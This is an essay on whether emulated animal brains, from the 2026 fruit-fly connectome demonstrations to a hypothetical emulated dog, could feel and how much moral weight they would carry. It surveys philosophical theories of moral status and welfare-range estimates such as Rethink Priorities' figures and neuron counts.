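The new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system prompted many public experiments in September 2026. People connected versions of it to the video games Doom and Minecraft, had it control a robot and set it up as a cryptocurrency trader. One experiment showed a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. A Reddit user worried that people were now torturing a virtual fly. Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

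One of his reasons is that he thinks the connectome is irrelevant in projects that rely on a flexible trained controller. He also examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was trained on one song and failed on others because it makes little use of what the fly sees.

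These facts make the videos almost worthless as evidence of feeling. They don't prove that the models feel nothing, since an inaccurate model might have experiences of its own. But the main reason to suspect that an emulation feels is that it copies an animal that feels, and these models copy too little of the animal for that to be a strong reason.

The principle of analogy leads to much the same result. Adult flies are sentience candidates on Birch's list, so an accurate emulation of one would deserve some caution. But there is plenty of evidence against sentience in Eon Systems' fly, since the 2024 model it used can't learn, has almost no counterpart of hunger, and its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. Carboncopies lists emotional valence, the good or bad quality of an experience, among the things besides control of the body that matter in an emulation. According to Gizmodo,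 Eon believes that a perfect digital copy of a brain's activity would be conscious, but its fly is far from a perfect copy.

By the earlier calculation, the chance that a simulated fly feels anything might be very small. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that living flies feel, a 40 per cent chance that functionalism is right, and a 1 per cent chance that such a crude model captures what matters. Multiplied together, these give 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,250. That might be a reason not to leave a simulated fly's pain-sensing neurons firing all night as a joke, since nothing is lost by switching them off, but it is not a reason to restrict research on the models. The estimate should rise if modellers add the missing chemistry, constant background activity and learning, and if the simulated neurons then behave like those of living flies in tests that nobody tuned them to pass.

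## Does a simpler mind have a lower moral status?

If an emulated dog can feel, it has some moral status under almost every modern theory, but philosophers disagree about how much. Some people who say that a dog counts for less than a human mean that its pain matters less than an equally bad human pain because the dog has a simpler mind. Others mean only that a dog usually has less to lose, and think that an equal loss matters as much for a dog as for a human.

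A little algebra keeps the two claims apart. Suppose that the moral importance of an event for some being is

*w* × *s*,

where *s*, the stake, is how much the being gains or loses, and *w*, the weight, is how much each unit of its gains and losses counts. Someone who believes in unequal weight gives dogs a lower *w* than humans. Someone who believes only in unequal interests keeps *w* the same for everyone and thinks that *s* is often smaller for a dog. The difference shows when the stakes are equal. If a man and a dog have equally painful burns and there is one dose of morphine, unequal weight favours the man. Unequal interests don't, unless the pain also costs him something further, such as a week's work.

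DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, use a healthy cat to illustrate unequal interests. An early death would deprive the cat of whatever good years it had left, but a person would usually lose more, including friendships, unfinished projects and a future they had already planned. Lifelong confinement to one house would harm both, but usually the person more. An owner may also overrule a cat for its own good, and need not send it to school. All of this is compatible with giving the cat's interests the same weight as a human's.

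DeGrazia has not always used "moral status" in the same way. In *Response* (1991), he argued that a person could have a higher moral status than a trout even if their comparable interests counted equally, since there is more reason to save the person in a lifeboat emergency. His *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) set out two models of degrees of status, which correspond to unequal weight and unequal interests. With Millum, he now treats only unequal weight as a difference in moral status. The newer usage is clearer, because otherwise two people could agree that a dog has "lower status" while disagreeing about whether its pain matters less.

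### No weight or equal weight

Immanuel Kant taught that only rational beings, who can recognise moral laws and bind themselves by them, matter for their own sake. In his view, people have duties concerning animals but owe them nothing. Kant thought that a man who shoots his faithful old dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but damages his capacity for the kindness he owes other people.

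Cases of hidden cruelty count against this view. DeGrazia and Millum imagine someone beating a wild bird to death where nobody will ever find out. Kant could answer that even secret cruelty coarsens the person who commits it, but the obvious reason why hitting a bird might do that, when hitting a rock doesn't, is that the bird suffers. Harm to an owner can't always explain the wrong either. *The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) describes kicking a dog with the permission of an owner who dislikes dogs. Most people would still think that the kick harms the dog and is wrong.

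Kant's view also has odd results for software. The damage to a keeper's character depends on how the emulated dog looks and sounds, whether or not it feels anything. A virtual dog trained to whimper convincingly would therefore deserve as much protection as an emulation in real pain, while an emulation that suffered without a body or voice might deserve none.

At the other extreme, Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, compares discounting an animal's interests merely because it isn't human to racism and sexism. He argues instead for equal consideration of interests, which means giving similar interests the same weight whoever has them. This doesn't require treating dogs and humans the same way. Jones writes in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* that Singer accepts that anticipation, detailed memory and a better grasp of what is happening can change how much a human has at stake.

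Those abilities can also make suffering easier to bear. McMahan (2021) points out in *Suffering and Moral Status* that knowing the cause of a pain, and whether it will stop, can soften it or make it worse. A hospital patient may know when the pain will end, but nobody can explain that to a dog. An animal with a simpler mind therefore doesn't always have less at stake, though it usually does when the harm is death.

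In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan defended equality through rights, arguing that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. According to the passage that Jones quotes, a subject-of-a-life has beliefs and desires, perception, memory, a sense of its own future, emotions, the ability to act on its goals, and a life that goes well or badly for it. Regan thought that normal mammals over a year old qualify, so an adult dog would. He still accepted that subjects-of-a-life can have unequal interests. If a lifeboat carried four humans and a dog but could hold only four of them, he would put the dog overboard, because it would lose less by dying than any of the humans would.

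Regan's list includes more than sentience, which could matter for an imperfect emulation. If a dog emulation could feel pain but, like the 2024 fruit fly model, could not learn, Singer would give its pain full weight, but its status would be uncertain under Regan's list.

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian who rejects Kant's conclusion about animals, doubts that it makes sense to rank creatures by moral importance. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that whatever is important must be important to somebody. A man's life and a dog's life each matter to the one living it, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to call either more important. She adds that when people treat their own good as worth pursuing, they value themselves as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and animals are such creatures too. Her position explains why a dog is not a mere tool, but it gives less help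 in deciding which of two patients should get the only dose of morphine.

DeGrazia and Millum think all sentient beings' comparable interests count equally, but only some beings have rights that protect them from being sacrificed for the greater good. Persons have these rights because they understand their lives as a kind of story, with a past they remember and plans they want to complete. Animals with some awareness of themselves over time have rights that are easier to override, and sentient animals without it have none. So a researcher might be allowed to cause a dog pain to prevent greater pain elsewhere, but not to do the same to a person. Someone could fairly call this a lower moral status under another name. But a laboratory could never justify hurting the dog by saying that its pain matters less, as it could if animals' interests had less weight.

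### The case for ranking

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan calls the equal-weight position "unitarianism" and argues against it. His premises are that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. He concludes that people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish, because each has these features to a greater degree than the next.

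Kagan expects about half a dozen levels of moral status at most, which people would normally assign by species, because moral rules have to be usable by people who know little about animal minds. As an illustration, he suggests a level just below persons for apes, whales, dolphins and squid, followed by one for dogs, pigs and parrots, one for rabbits, cows and squirrels, one for fish, reptiles and most birds, and a last one for insects and spiders. McMahan explains that, on this view, if an animal had half a person's status, suffering of −10 would make the outcome worse by only 5. Kagan insists that this excuses very little, and calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

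Kagan's argument depends mostly on his first premise, which is open to doubt. If a being has moral standing simply because it has interests, then standing doesn't come in degrees, because a dog either has interests or it doesn't. Ranking beings by mental sophistication follows only if planning and self-awareness themselves help to give a being its standing. These abilities already increase how much a human can lose, so if they also give that loss more weight, we count them twice.

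Kagan could reply that one fact can matter in two ways, and that only a hierarchy gives acceptable answers in practice. He argues elsewhere that equal weight leads to conclusions most people find absurd. But the philosopher Nicolas Delon complains that the reasoning sometimes sounds like "Come on, we're not going to help rats!" DeGrazia and Millum give reasons to distrust such reactions. People have a stake in the outcome, tend to undervalue those who seem different from them, and hear no objection from the animals. A company that owned emulated dogs would have an even more direct interest in ranking them low.

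McMahan has a better argument for ranking, about killing. Suppose a woman of twenty will die within hours unless she gets an organ. Surgeons could take it from a young pig with ten good years ahead of it, or from a dying man who has a few days left, no friends or family, and no wish to be a donor. The pig has more good life to lose. Nearly everyone would still say the surgeons should kill the pig, even if the man's organ was slightly more likely to work. The size of the loss can't explain this, so McMahan concludes that the man has a higher moral status.

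The example supports stronger protection for persons, but it doesn't show that a pig's pain matters less. The man has refused, so the surgeons would be overriding his decision about his own body. DeGrazia and Millum could therefore explain the verdict by appealing to his rights and still give equal weight to comparable interests.

McMahan tests whether moral status also affects how much suffering matters by imagining "unconnected individuals", beings that feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or expectations to connect one moment to the next. He thinks such a being is little more than a place where experiences occur, and that replacing it with an exact duplicate would make no difference. Its pain is still bad, but he finds it hard to believe that preventing it is as important as preventing equal pain in a person. He suggests that a person's status might multiply the weight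 of their suffering. If the unconnected being's suffering was −100 and the person's was −90, a multiplier of 2 would make the person's suffering count as −180, so preventing it would take priority.

A dog remembers, wants and expects things, so it is not an unconnected individual. McMahan therefore tries a second comparison, based on his own experience of kidney stones. The pain pushed out all other thought, and he supposes that a dog could have a nearly identical experience. If a stranger who could relieve only one of them tossed a coin and helped the dog, McMahan could complain that a fellow human should have favoured him, or that the pain was depriving him of more. He doubts that he could honestly complain that he had the higher moral status.

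He thinks that moral status affects how wrong it is to kill, and he sees no deep difference between reasons against killing and reasons against causing pain. He therefore leans towards saying that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less, but he cannot believe that it matters much less. So even on one of the more careful defences of ranking, a dog's simpler mind gives its keeper little excuse for letting the dog suffer.

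### Where humans and dogs overlap

Some humans have cognitive capacities no greater than a dog's. Newborn babies do not plan or reason, and a few people with profound intellectual disabilities never acquire language or make long-term plans. If such capacities determine how much a being's pain counts, these people's pain counts no more than a dog's, and less than other people's. Almost nobody accepts that. So either these capacities don't determine how much pain counts, or something else gives these humans a higher moral status than dogs. Jones adds that choosing a different capacity doesn't solve the problem, because for any proposed ability, some humans lack it and some animals have it to some degree.

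The argument makes many disabled people and their families uneasy, with good reason. Jones cites Sunaura Taylor and Daniel Salomon, who object to measuring everyone else against the typical human mind. But Singer and others use the overlap to raise the status of animals, and the argument doesn't require anyone to lower the status of disabled people.

Equal weight doesn't remove every difficulty. If death harms a dog less because it has fewer plans, the same would seem to be true of a human with equally few plans. DeGrazia and Millum extend rights to some humans who are not persons in their sense, but they need a separate argument to do so. Equal weight completely avoids this overlap between humans and animals for suffering, but the overlap remains a problem for anyone who lets mental complexity affect the wrongness of killing.

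DeGrazia and Millum reject the reply that being human is enough for high moral status. They argue that every human also belongs to many other biological groups, such as primates, mammals and vertebrates, and that it is arbitrary to pick out the species. Being human cannot be necessary for high status either. Jones mentions Sarek, Spock's father in *Star Trek*, a Vulcan who plainly matters morally.

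A more careful reply is that a human who will never reason still shares the status of other humans, because members of the species typically do reason. Jones presents McMahan's counterexample of a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee with a mind raised by gene therapy to the level of a human person's. The Superchimp surely deserves a person's status, even though chimpanzees don't typically think at that level. If the norm for chimpanzees doesn't lower the Superchimp's status, it is hard to see why the norm for humans should raise the status of a human who will never reason.

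Emulations make this reply look even weaker. An emulated dog has no genes, parents or offspring, so it's doubtful that it belongs to any species. The same would be true of an emulated human. If full moral status depended on species membership, a mind that thought, remembered and suffered exactly as a particular woman had could lack it.

Kagan proposes a different way to raise the moral status of these humans. Many of them could have been persons if not for an accident or illness. He calls such people modal persons and thinks this lost possibility gives them a higher status than animals with similar minds. He admits that this only reduces the problem, since they would still rank below other people.

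DeGrazia compares Kagan's proposal to the case of a kicker in American football, who earns no points for a field goal that he missed but might have made. In a reply that BioEdge quotes, he allows that we may regret an accident that stopped someone from becoming a person, but doubts that the lost possibility can raise anyone's status. DeGrazia also asks about two infants with similar impairments, one injured at birth and the other with a genetic condition that always ruled out personhood. Only the first could have been a person, so Kagan's idea would give them different statuses, which seems unfair to the second.

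McMahan's *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) raises the same difficulty using personal identity. A person can survive brain damage, so an injured human might once have been a person, or might have become one. But McMahan doubts that someone whose genes could never have produced a brain capable of a person's mental life could have been a person, because a child with different genes would have been somebody else. If he is right, Kagan's proposal would leave out some of the humans it was meant to protect.

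His preference for simple rules gives him a more practical answer. People are bad at judging which severely impaired humans fall just short of being persons, so the best rules might give nearly all of them the status of persons. This is sensible as policy, but it makes their equality depend on our ignorance. Most people believe that a disabled child would matter equally even to an observer who knew everything about the child's mind. The principle that equal suffering deserves equal weight explains this belief far more directly.

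### Does being software change anything?

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) rejects two reasons for discounting an emulated dog that are unrelated to its intelligence, namely that it runs on silicon and that engineers made it. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the same rule to beings that differ only in how they came to exist.

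Ordinary cases support both principles. Nobody thinks that a woman matters less because she has a cochlear implant, or that a child matters less because of being conceived through IVF. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that creators may still have special duties to the minds they make, just as parents have duties to their own children that they don't have to other people's. So the maker of an emulated dog can owe it more than a stranger does, even though the dog's moral status is the same for both.

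If we accept that an emulated dog hurts just as the living dog did, both principles rule out ignoring its pain because it is "only software". Neither shows that an emulation feels anything, because both apply only when two beings have the same experience. *Robots with Moral Status?* (DeGrazia, 2022) uses the similar phrase "substrate nondiscrimination" for a different idea, which is keeping an open mind about which materials could produce consciousness.

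According to DeGrazia, it doesn't matter either that the dog isn't alive. A plant needs water and a car needs oil, but neither cares whether its needs are met. He thinks a being has interests when things can feel good or bad to it, and that a sentient robot would have interests without being alive. Korsgaard's theory fits emulations less neatly, because it starts from living organisms that act to keep themselves going. An emulated dog would seek food and avoid danger, but its survival would depend on its keeper's electricity. Still, if it felt hunger and fear, it would be odd to conclude that nothing could be good or bad for it.

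Equal status doesn't always call for equal treatment. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, argues that a being's body shapes what it can do and therefore what it comes to want. One of his examples is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, who holds thousands of conversations at once and whose idea of love makes no sense to her human partner. An emulated dog would differ less drastically from a living one. It wouldn't starve without food, for instance, but if it still felt hunger, it would need something to relieve that hunger.

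A more radical position would make it less important whether emulated animals can feel. Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that sentience probably doesn't have the special moral importance that most theories give it. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are nothing more than physical processes. Consciousness doesn't seem physical when we look inward, so if materialism is true, either consciousness as we picture it doesn't exist, or it exists but is quite different from how it seems.

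We are confident that pain is bad largely because we seem to see its badness directly when we feel it. Kammerer concludes that if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we should also trust it less about pain's value. He also concludes that consciousness may have no sharp boundary, so that for some creatures there would be no definite answer to whether they were conscious. In that case, consciousness couldn't separate those who matter from those who don't.

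He suggests caring about desires instead. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and wanting depends on what a state does in the animal's mind. An accurate emulation would reproduce that role, so a keeper might have a reason to relieve an emulated dog's pain even if the dog felt nothing. The philosopher Neil Levy (2020) likewise argues in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious* that mental states without any conscious feel could give an animal moral standing.

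Kammerer notes that some researchers credit even bacteria with a rudimentary kind of valuing, but thinks that sophisticated desires matter more than the most basic ones. On this view, a dog that wants its owner to come home would fall between a bacterium and a human who cares about a child's future.

Anyone who thinks consciousness is not purely physical will reject Kammerer's first step. DeGrazia and Millum would reject the last one, because they think a desire includes a tendency to feel satisfied or frustrated, which would mean that a system without feelings has no desires. Leonard Dung has also defended the importance of sentience against Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). Kammerer's view is useful because a mind's inability to feel might not settle its moral status. Still, if an anaesthetised dog's brain showed some unconscious trace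 of wanting the surgeon to stop, few people would think this nearly as bad as a dog in agony.

### Three versions of one dog

The table shows how each theory would treat three hypothetical beings: a source animal called Rex, a faithful emulation that feels what Rex would feel, and a later version that engineers have edited until it can reason, talk and plan like an adult human. We assume that the edited version is sentient too.

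| View | Rex | Faithful emulation | Edited emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | No duties to him | No duties to it | Full status, if rational |
| Singer | Equal weight | Equal weight | Equal weight, more at stake |
| Regan | Equal inherent value | Equal inherent value | Equal inherent value |
| Korsgaard | An end in himself | Probably the same | An end in itself |
| DeGrazia and Millum | Equal weight, weaker rights at most | Same as Rex | Equal weight, full rights |
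| Kagan | Below a person | Same as Rex | A person's status |
| McMahan | Suffering counts slightly less, killing much less | Same as Rex | A person's status |
| Kammerer | Depends on his desires | Same, even without feeling | Richer desires count for more |

None of these theories gives much reason to treat the faithful emulation worse than Rex if it has the same experiences. They also imply that the edited emulation should have at least as much protection as a human. Kagan discusses a similar case, a golden retriever that a "supervitamin" has turned into a person. If the dog began telling us its plans for next summer, he writes, we should give it the same status as ourselves, although it would still be a dog.

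Engineers would probably turn an emulated dog into a person in stages, and it would be hard to say when it became one. McMahan observes that children also acquire their abilities gradually, and that there is no week in which a child passes from an animal's status to a person's. He takes this to support a status that rises smoothly with capacity. One problem with a smooth scale is that adults, who also differ in their capacities, would differ slightly in status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the widely discussed objection to a stepped scale that a tiny difference in ability shouldn't move a being from one tier to another. If a hundred small edits turned the dog into a person, it would be strange if its pain counted twice as much after edit 61 as before it.

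Kagan accepts somewhat rough boundaries because simple rules need them. Singer needs no boundary for pain, because it would count equally before and after every edit. DeGrazia and Millum would need a boundary only for rights. The editing also need not stop at a human level. Kagan accepts that beings with greater capacities than ours could have a higher status, so on his view the dog might eventually have a higher status than its keeper. If their interests had equal weight instead, the dog could have more to lose than its keeper, but the same headache would matter equally in either of them.

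### Tooley's kitten

The edited emulation has a person's status because of what it can already do. The unedited one cannot do these things, but a software update might be enough to let it. Some people, most often when discussing human embryos, think that the potential to become a person gives a being a higher status now. Michael Tooley argued against this idea in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) with a thought experiment about a kitten.

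Tooley imagines a chemical that, injected into a newborn kitten, would make it grow up with the mind of an adult human. He thinks nobody would have a duty to inject every kitten. He also thinks the chemical's invention would not make killing an uninjected kitten as serious as killing a person, since it would still be an ordinary kitten.

Someone who thinks potential matters morally could reply that an embryo develops by itself, while the kitten needs outside help. So Tooley supposes that someone has already injected the kitten, but its mind has not yet begun to change. It will now become a person unless someone intervenes. He argues that stopping this process is no worse than never starting it, if the motives are the same and nothing else morally relevant differs. If it was permissible to withhold the injection, it is permissible to reverse it. The kitten's potential therefore gives it no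 right to become a person, and by the same reasoning, neither does an embryo's.

People who see a moral difference between stopping a process and failing to start it will object to the last step. The emulated dog makes their position harder to defend. Suppose its keeper schedules the upgrade for midnight and cancels it a minute earlier. Nothing in the dog's simulated brain has changed, and it is hard to believe that cancelling the upgrade was gravely wrong if never scheduling it would have been innocent.

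The dog might still lose something by not being upgraded, because life as a person could have been better for it. But McMahan measures a being's present interest in a future partly by how closely its mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy that future. A dog has few psychological links to the person it would become, even if that person remembered being a dog. Its interest in the upgrade would therefore be small, and having that interest is different from having a higher moral status.

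A similar case tests Kagan's idea that lost possibilities can raise a being's moral status. If an injection could turn cats into persons, a cat whose owner declined it years ago could have been a person. If that alone raised the cat's status, every cat would have gained status when the injection came on the market. Likewise, every emulated dog would gain status when someone finished writing an upgrade that could make it a person. Kagan could reply that only close possibilities count, and that becoming a person is too remote for an ordinary dog. But for an emulated dog, how close the possibility is might depend on whether its keeper has downloaded the upgrade, and that surely doesn't make the dog's pain matter more.

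A planned upgrade is different from a merely possible one. DeGrazia and Millum argue that potential by itself confers no status, but that the likelihood of future interests affects how we should act now. Their example is a woman who intends to carry her pregnancy to term. Injuring the fetus is wrong because a child will probably live with the injury, even if the fetus cannot yet feel anything. Similarly, if the engineers intend to turn the emulated dog into a person next month, they should avoid careless changes today that would leave that person with a damaged memory or chronic pain.

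## How would a dog's welfare compare with a human's, and do speed and copying change the sum?

Even if equal pains deserve equal weight, a dog's worst pain could be milder than a human's worst. Comparing injuries doesn't settle whether it is. Health economists rate a human's broken thigh bone at about 0.3 on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1. Most hens in conventional cages have a broken breastbone. Fischer (2023) points out in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted* that if hens feel far less than humans do, the right figure for that injury could be something like 0.00003 rather than 0.3.

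His solution is the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states a being can be in at a time. For humans, he takes "best" to mean the average welfare of an average person in full health, not the happiest moment of anyone's life. Suppose the human range runs from −50 to +50 and a dog's is half as wide, from −25 to +25. A dog halfway from zero to its worst state would be at −12.5, as badly off as a human a quarter of the way to theirs. The comparison also depends on where zero falls. A range from −45 to +5 is equally wide, but a dog with that range could suffer nearly as badly as a human.

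A welfare range compares capacity for welfare at a single moment, and a human life contains more moments than a dog's, so a range of 0.5 doesn't make two dogs worth one person. A dog that lives for 12 years with a range of 0.5 has a total capacity for welfare of 6, against 80 for a human who lives for 80 years. But an emulated dog could live longer than 12 years. If its keeper ran it for 160 years of experience, its total capacity would equal the human's.

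### How Rethink Priorities gets its numbers

Fischer led the most thorough attempt to estimate welfare ranges, the Moral Weight Project, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran from 2021 to 2023. Its estimates rest on two large assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. The other is that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them, which Singer accepts and Kagan denies.

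No instrument can measure how intense a feeling is, so Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* starts from what feelings do for an animal. An animal may use pain to judge how bad something is, compare options, or learn what to avoid. An animal that does these things in more complex ways might have a wider range of feeling. Rethink Priorities therefore searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 90 traits, such as parental care, a concept of self, and reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit once it stops bringing a reward. The table has many gaps, especially for emotional traits, and the search rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait.

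Several models then turned the traits into ranges. The simplest gives one point per trait, so an animal with half the traits humans have gets a range of 0.5. Another uses neuron counts. The "undiluted experiences" model is based on the idea that complex thought weakens feeling, so it can give an animal a wider range than a human. The researchers left out a model that gives every species the same range, because critics could accuse them of biasing the results in favour of animals. For the models they kept, a computer repeatedly drew random values consistent with the evidence and pooled the results. They then adjusted the figures for how fast each species might experience time and for the chance that it is sentient.

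The table gives the results for five of the eleven species, as fractions of the human range.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |

The upper figure for pigs is about 200 times the lower one. The lower figure, 0.005, comes from the neuron-count model, and without that model it would be 0.20. The project's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, gives pigs a mean of 0.44. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer stands by a looser claim, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones.

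*Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (Brobin, 2026) raises several good objections. The one-point-per-trait model treats traits as either present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos would get the same credit for being social. A list of 5,000 traits instead of the model's 48 would probably favour cleverer animals, because they have more specialised abilities. Some traits could also count either for or against a wider range of welfare. For example, if anxiety blocks out other emotions, an animal that can feel anxious may not have a wider range. Fischer replied that he agreed and had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He called the models "toy models" that make sense only alongside more general arguments that species differ little in how intensely they can feel. But he said people should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

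A more basic difficulty is that the data may fit several comparisons equally well. The philosopher Heather Browning imagines a zookeeper who can help either one lion or ten lungfish and wants the largest gain in welfare. The zookeeper could observe how close each animal is to its own best condition, but those observations would be the same whether lions feel everything more intensely than lungfish or the other way round.

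### From pigs to dogs

Dogs and cats are not among the eleven species. The pig is the only mammal among them, so its median of 0.515 is the nearest available figure. Using it for a dog assumes that dogs have about as many of the relevant traits as pigs, and that scientists have studied both equally well. The second assumption is probably false, because there is far more research on the minds of dogs than on those of pigs. Rethink Priorities counts missing evidence against an animal, so a dog might score higher even if it felt no more than a pig does.

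There is some reason to think the true difference is small. According to Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, humans and other mammals probably share a roughly similar range of intensity. Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities, has also used pigs to stand in for pet dogs and cats, but its spreadsheet gives pigs a range of 1, the same as a human's. Using pigs as a stand-in can therefore put a dog's range at half of a human's or equal to it, depending on the estimate for pigs.

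Brain scans provide some direct evidence about dogs. *Advances in Neuroscience Strengthen Ethical Opposition to Harmful Experiments on Dogs* (Bailey, 2017) discusses experiments in which pet dogs lay awake and unrestrained in a scanner. People and things the dogs liked activated the caudate nucleus, a region involved in enjoyment and expectation, about as strongly as in humans. Bailey, who works for the campaign group Cruelty Free International, also quotes scientists who compare a dog's mind to that of a two- or three-year-old child. The scans support the view that dogs enjoy things, but they can't show that a dog's pleasure is as intense as a person's, and they provide little evidence about pain.

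Rethink Priorities has already reduced its pig figure of 0.515 to account for the chance that pigs feel nothing, so the figure needs correcting before anyone applies it to an emulated dog. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a mean probability of 0.925 that pigs are sentient, and dividing 0.515 by 0.925 gives a range of roughly 0.56 for a pig that does feel. If a dog's range is the same and there is a 10 per cent chance that the emulation feels anything, its expected range is 0.056. Skipping the division would also count the doubt about living pigs against the emulated dog. The error would be small for the dog, but it would roughly halve the result for an emulated bee, because the mean probability that living bees are sentient is only 0.466.

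People who reject hedonism may want a lower figure. If friendship and achievement are good for us apart from how they feel, a human has more to gain and lose than we would estimate from the intensity of feeling alone. Rethink Priorities thinks this could reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds, but not by much more. A two-thirds reduction would lower 0.56 to about 0.19.

### Counting neurons

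Comparing brains seems a simpler way to rank animals. In 2017, Débora Jardim-Messeder, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues published neuron counts for the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in eight carnivore species. Their figure for dogs is the average of two animals, a small mixed-breed dog with 429 million neurons and a golden retriever with 627 million.

| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Share of the human figure |
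|---|---|---|
| Cat | about 250 million | 1.6% |
| Dog | about 530 million | 3.3% |
| Human | about 16 billion | 100% |

If moral weight were proportional to these cortical neuron counts, one human would count for about 30 dogs or 64 cats, and a dog for about two cats. The golden retriever would matter nearly 50% more than the mixed-breed dog. A brown bear would matter about as much as a cat, because it has about as many cortical neurons despite its much larger cortex. A long-finned pilot whale, with about 37 billion cortical neurons, would matter more than twice as much as a person.

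The case for counting neurons is weak, though someone could still accept these results. Brobin, drawing on work by Adam Shriver, notes that many neurons may serve tasks such as arithmetic and contribute nothing to feeling. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of synapses. And if the midbrain produces feeling, as some researchers think, counting neurons in the cortex measures the wrong region.

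Nor does anyone know how quickly feeling should grow with the number of neurons. In a comment on Brobin's essay, Vasco Grilo considers welfare ranges proportional to

*N*ᵃ,

where *N* is an animal's total number of neurons and the exponent *a* lies anywhere from 0 to 2. He finds that an exponent of 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book fairly well. A dog has about 2.2 billion neurons in its whole brain and a human about 86 billion, so that exponent would give the dog half a human's range. An exponent of 1 would give it 2.6 per cent, and an exponent of 2 less than a tenth of 1 per cent. The neuron count is the same in all three cases, and the choice of exponent does nearly all the work.

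Counting neurons to compare welfare is even stranger with software, because a programmer could replace each simulated neuron with two that share its work without changing the dog's behaviour. The emulation would then have twice as many neurons, but it is hard to see why its pain would be twice as bad.

### Does less understanding mean less suffering?

A person can dread an operation for weeks before it happens. In 2006, the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues let volunteers choose between electric shocks of different strengths and delays, and some chose a stronger shock soon over a weaker one later to avoid the wait. A dog doesn't worry about surgery scheduled for next week, or wonder afterwards whether it will ever work again. The person may therefore suffer more overall, even if the wound hurts both equally.

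Dogs do feel some dread, though. Dorothea Döring and colleagues watched 135 dogs at a veterinary practice in 2009. Nearly four in five were fearful on the examination table, and about one in eight had to be dragged or carried in. Dogs that had had only good experiences there were less afraid. A dog can evidently learn to fear a place without being able to think about a future date. Its dread is probably shorter than a person's because it needs a cue, such as the smell of the clinic.

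A poor memory may not reduce a dog's suffering much either. In 2010, Justin Feinstein and colleagues showed sad films to people whose brain damage prevented them from forming new memories. The patients stayed sad after they had forgotten the films. If dogs are similar, an emulated dog could remain distressed by an experiment it had forgotten.

Unlike McMahan's hospital patient, a cat in a carrier can't know that it will be home by lunchtime. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found in 1967 that a dog's sense of control matters too. They gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them, by pressing a panel. When both dogs could later escape new shocks by jumping a barrier, those that had controlled the earlier shocks usually did, but most of the others didn't. The experiment tested control rather than understanding, but it shows that identical shocks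 can do very different amounts of harm.

Dogs can also take comfort without an explanation. In a 2017 experiment by Erika Csoltova and colleagues, dogs being examined by a vet had lower heart rates and tried to jump off the table less often when their owners stroked and talked to them. An emulated dog might benefit in the same way, but only if its virtual world contained a voice or a hand that it recognised.

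Whether human understanding makes suffering worse or better therefore depends on the kind of suffering. It adds most to the harm of a threat or a lasting loss, and it helps most with a long pain that has a harmless cause and a predictable end. During a pain as severe as McMahan's kidney stones, thought may make little difference. Rethink Priorities likewise reports that some aspects of cognitive sophistication seem to go with a wider range of intensity and others with a narrower one. A laboratory could reasonably assume that an emulated dog won't worry about next week's experiment, but it shouldn't count the dog's constant pain for less on that basis.

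### One day at ten times normal speed

These comparisons concern living animals. Bostrom warns that digital minds might differ from animal minds in many ways, so we can't assume that what suits one will suit the other. Copying and speed are two obvious differences. Suppose that a laboratory runs 100 copies of an emulated dog at ten times normal speed for one day. If experienced time scales with running speed, the total is

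100 copies × 10 × 1 day = 1,000 dog-days,

or about two years and nine months of a dog's life between one morning and the next.

We can use a welfare range to compare this with harm to humans. If each dog has a range of 0.5 and is mildly ill, a tenth of the way to its worst state, the harm is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50. On Fischer's scale, that equals the loss of 50 days of healthy human life. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the emulations feel anything, the expected loss falls to 5 days, which is still a lot for one day of mild illness.

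If an emulated dog's brain ran faster than its body and surroundings, the world would seem slow to it. A dog running at ten times normal speed in a real-time robot body would see its owner's hand creep towards it. If the owner went to work for ten hours, the dog would be alone for what felt like more than four days. To avoid this, a keeper would have to speed up the dog's body, surroundings and company as well, or slow the dog down.

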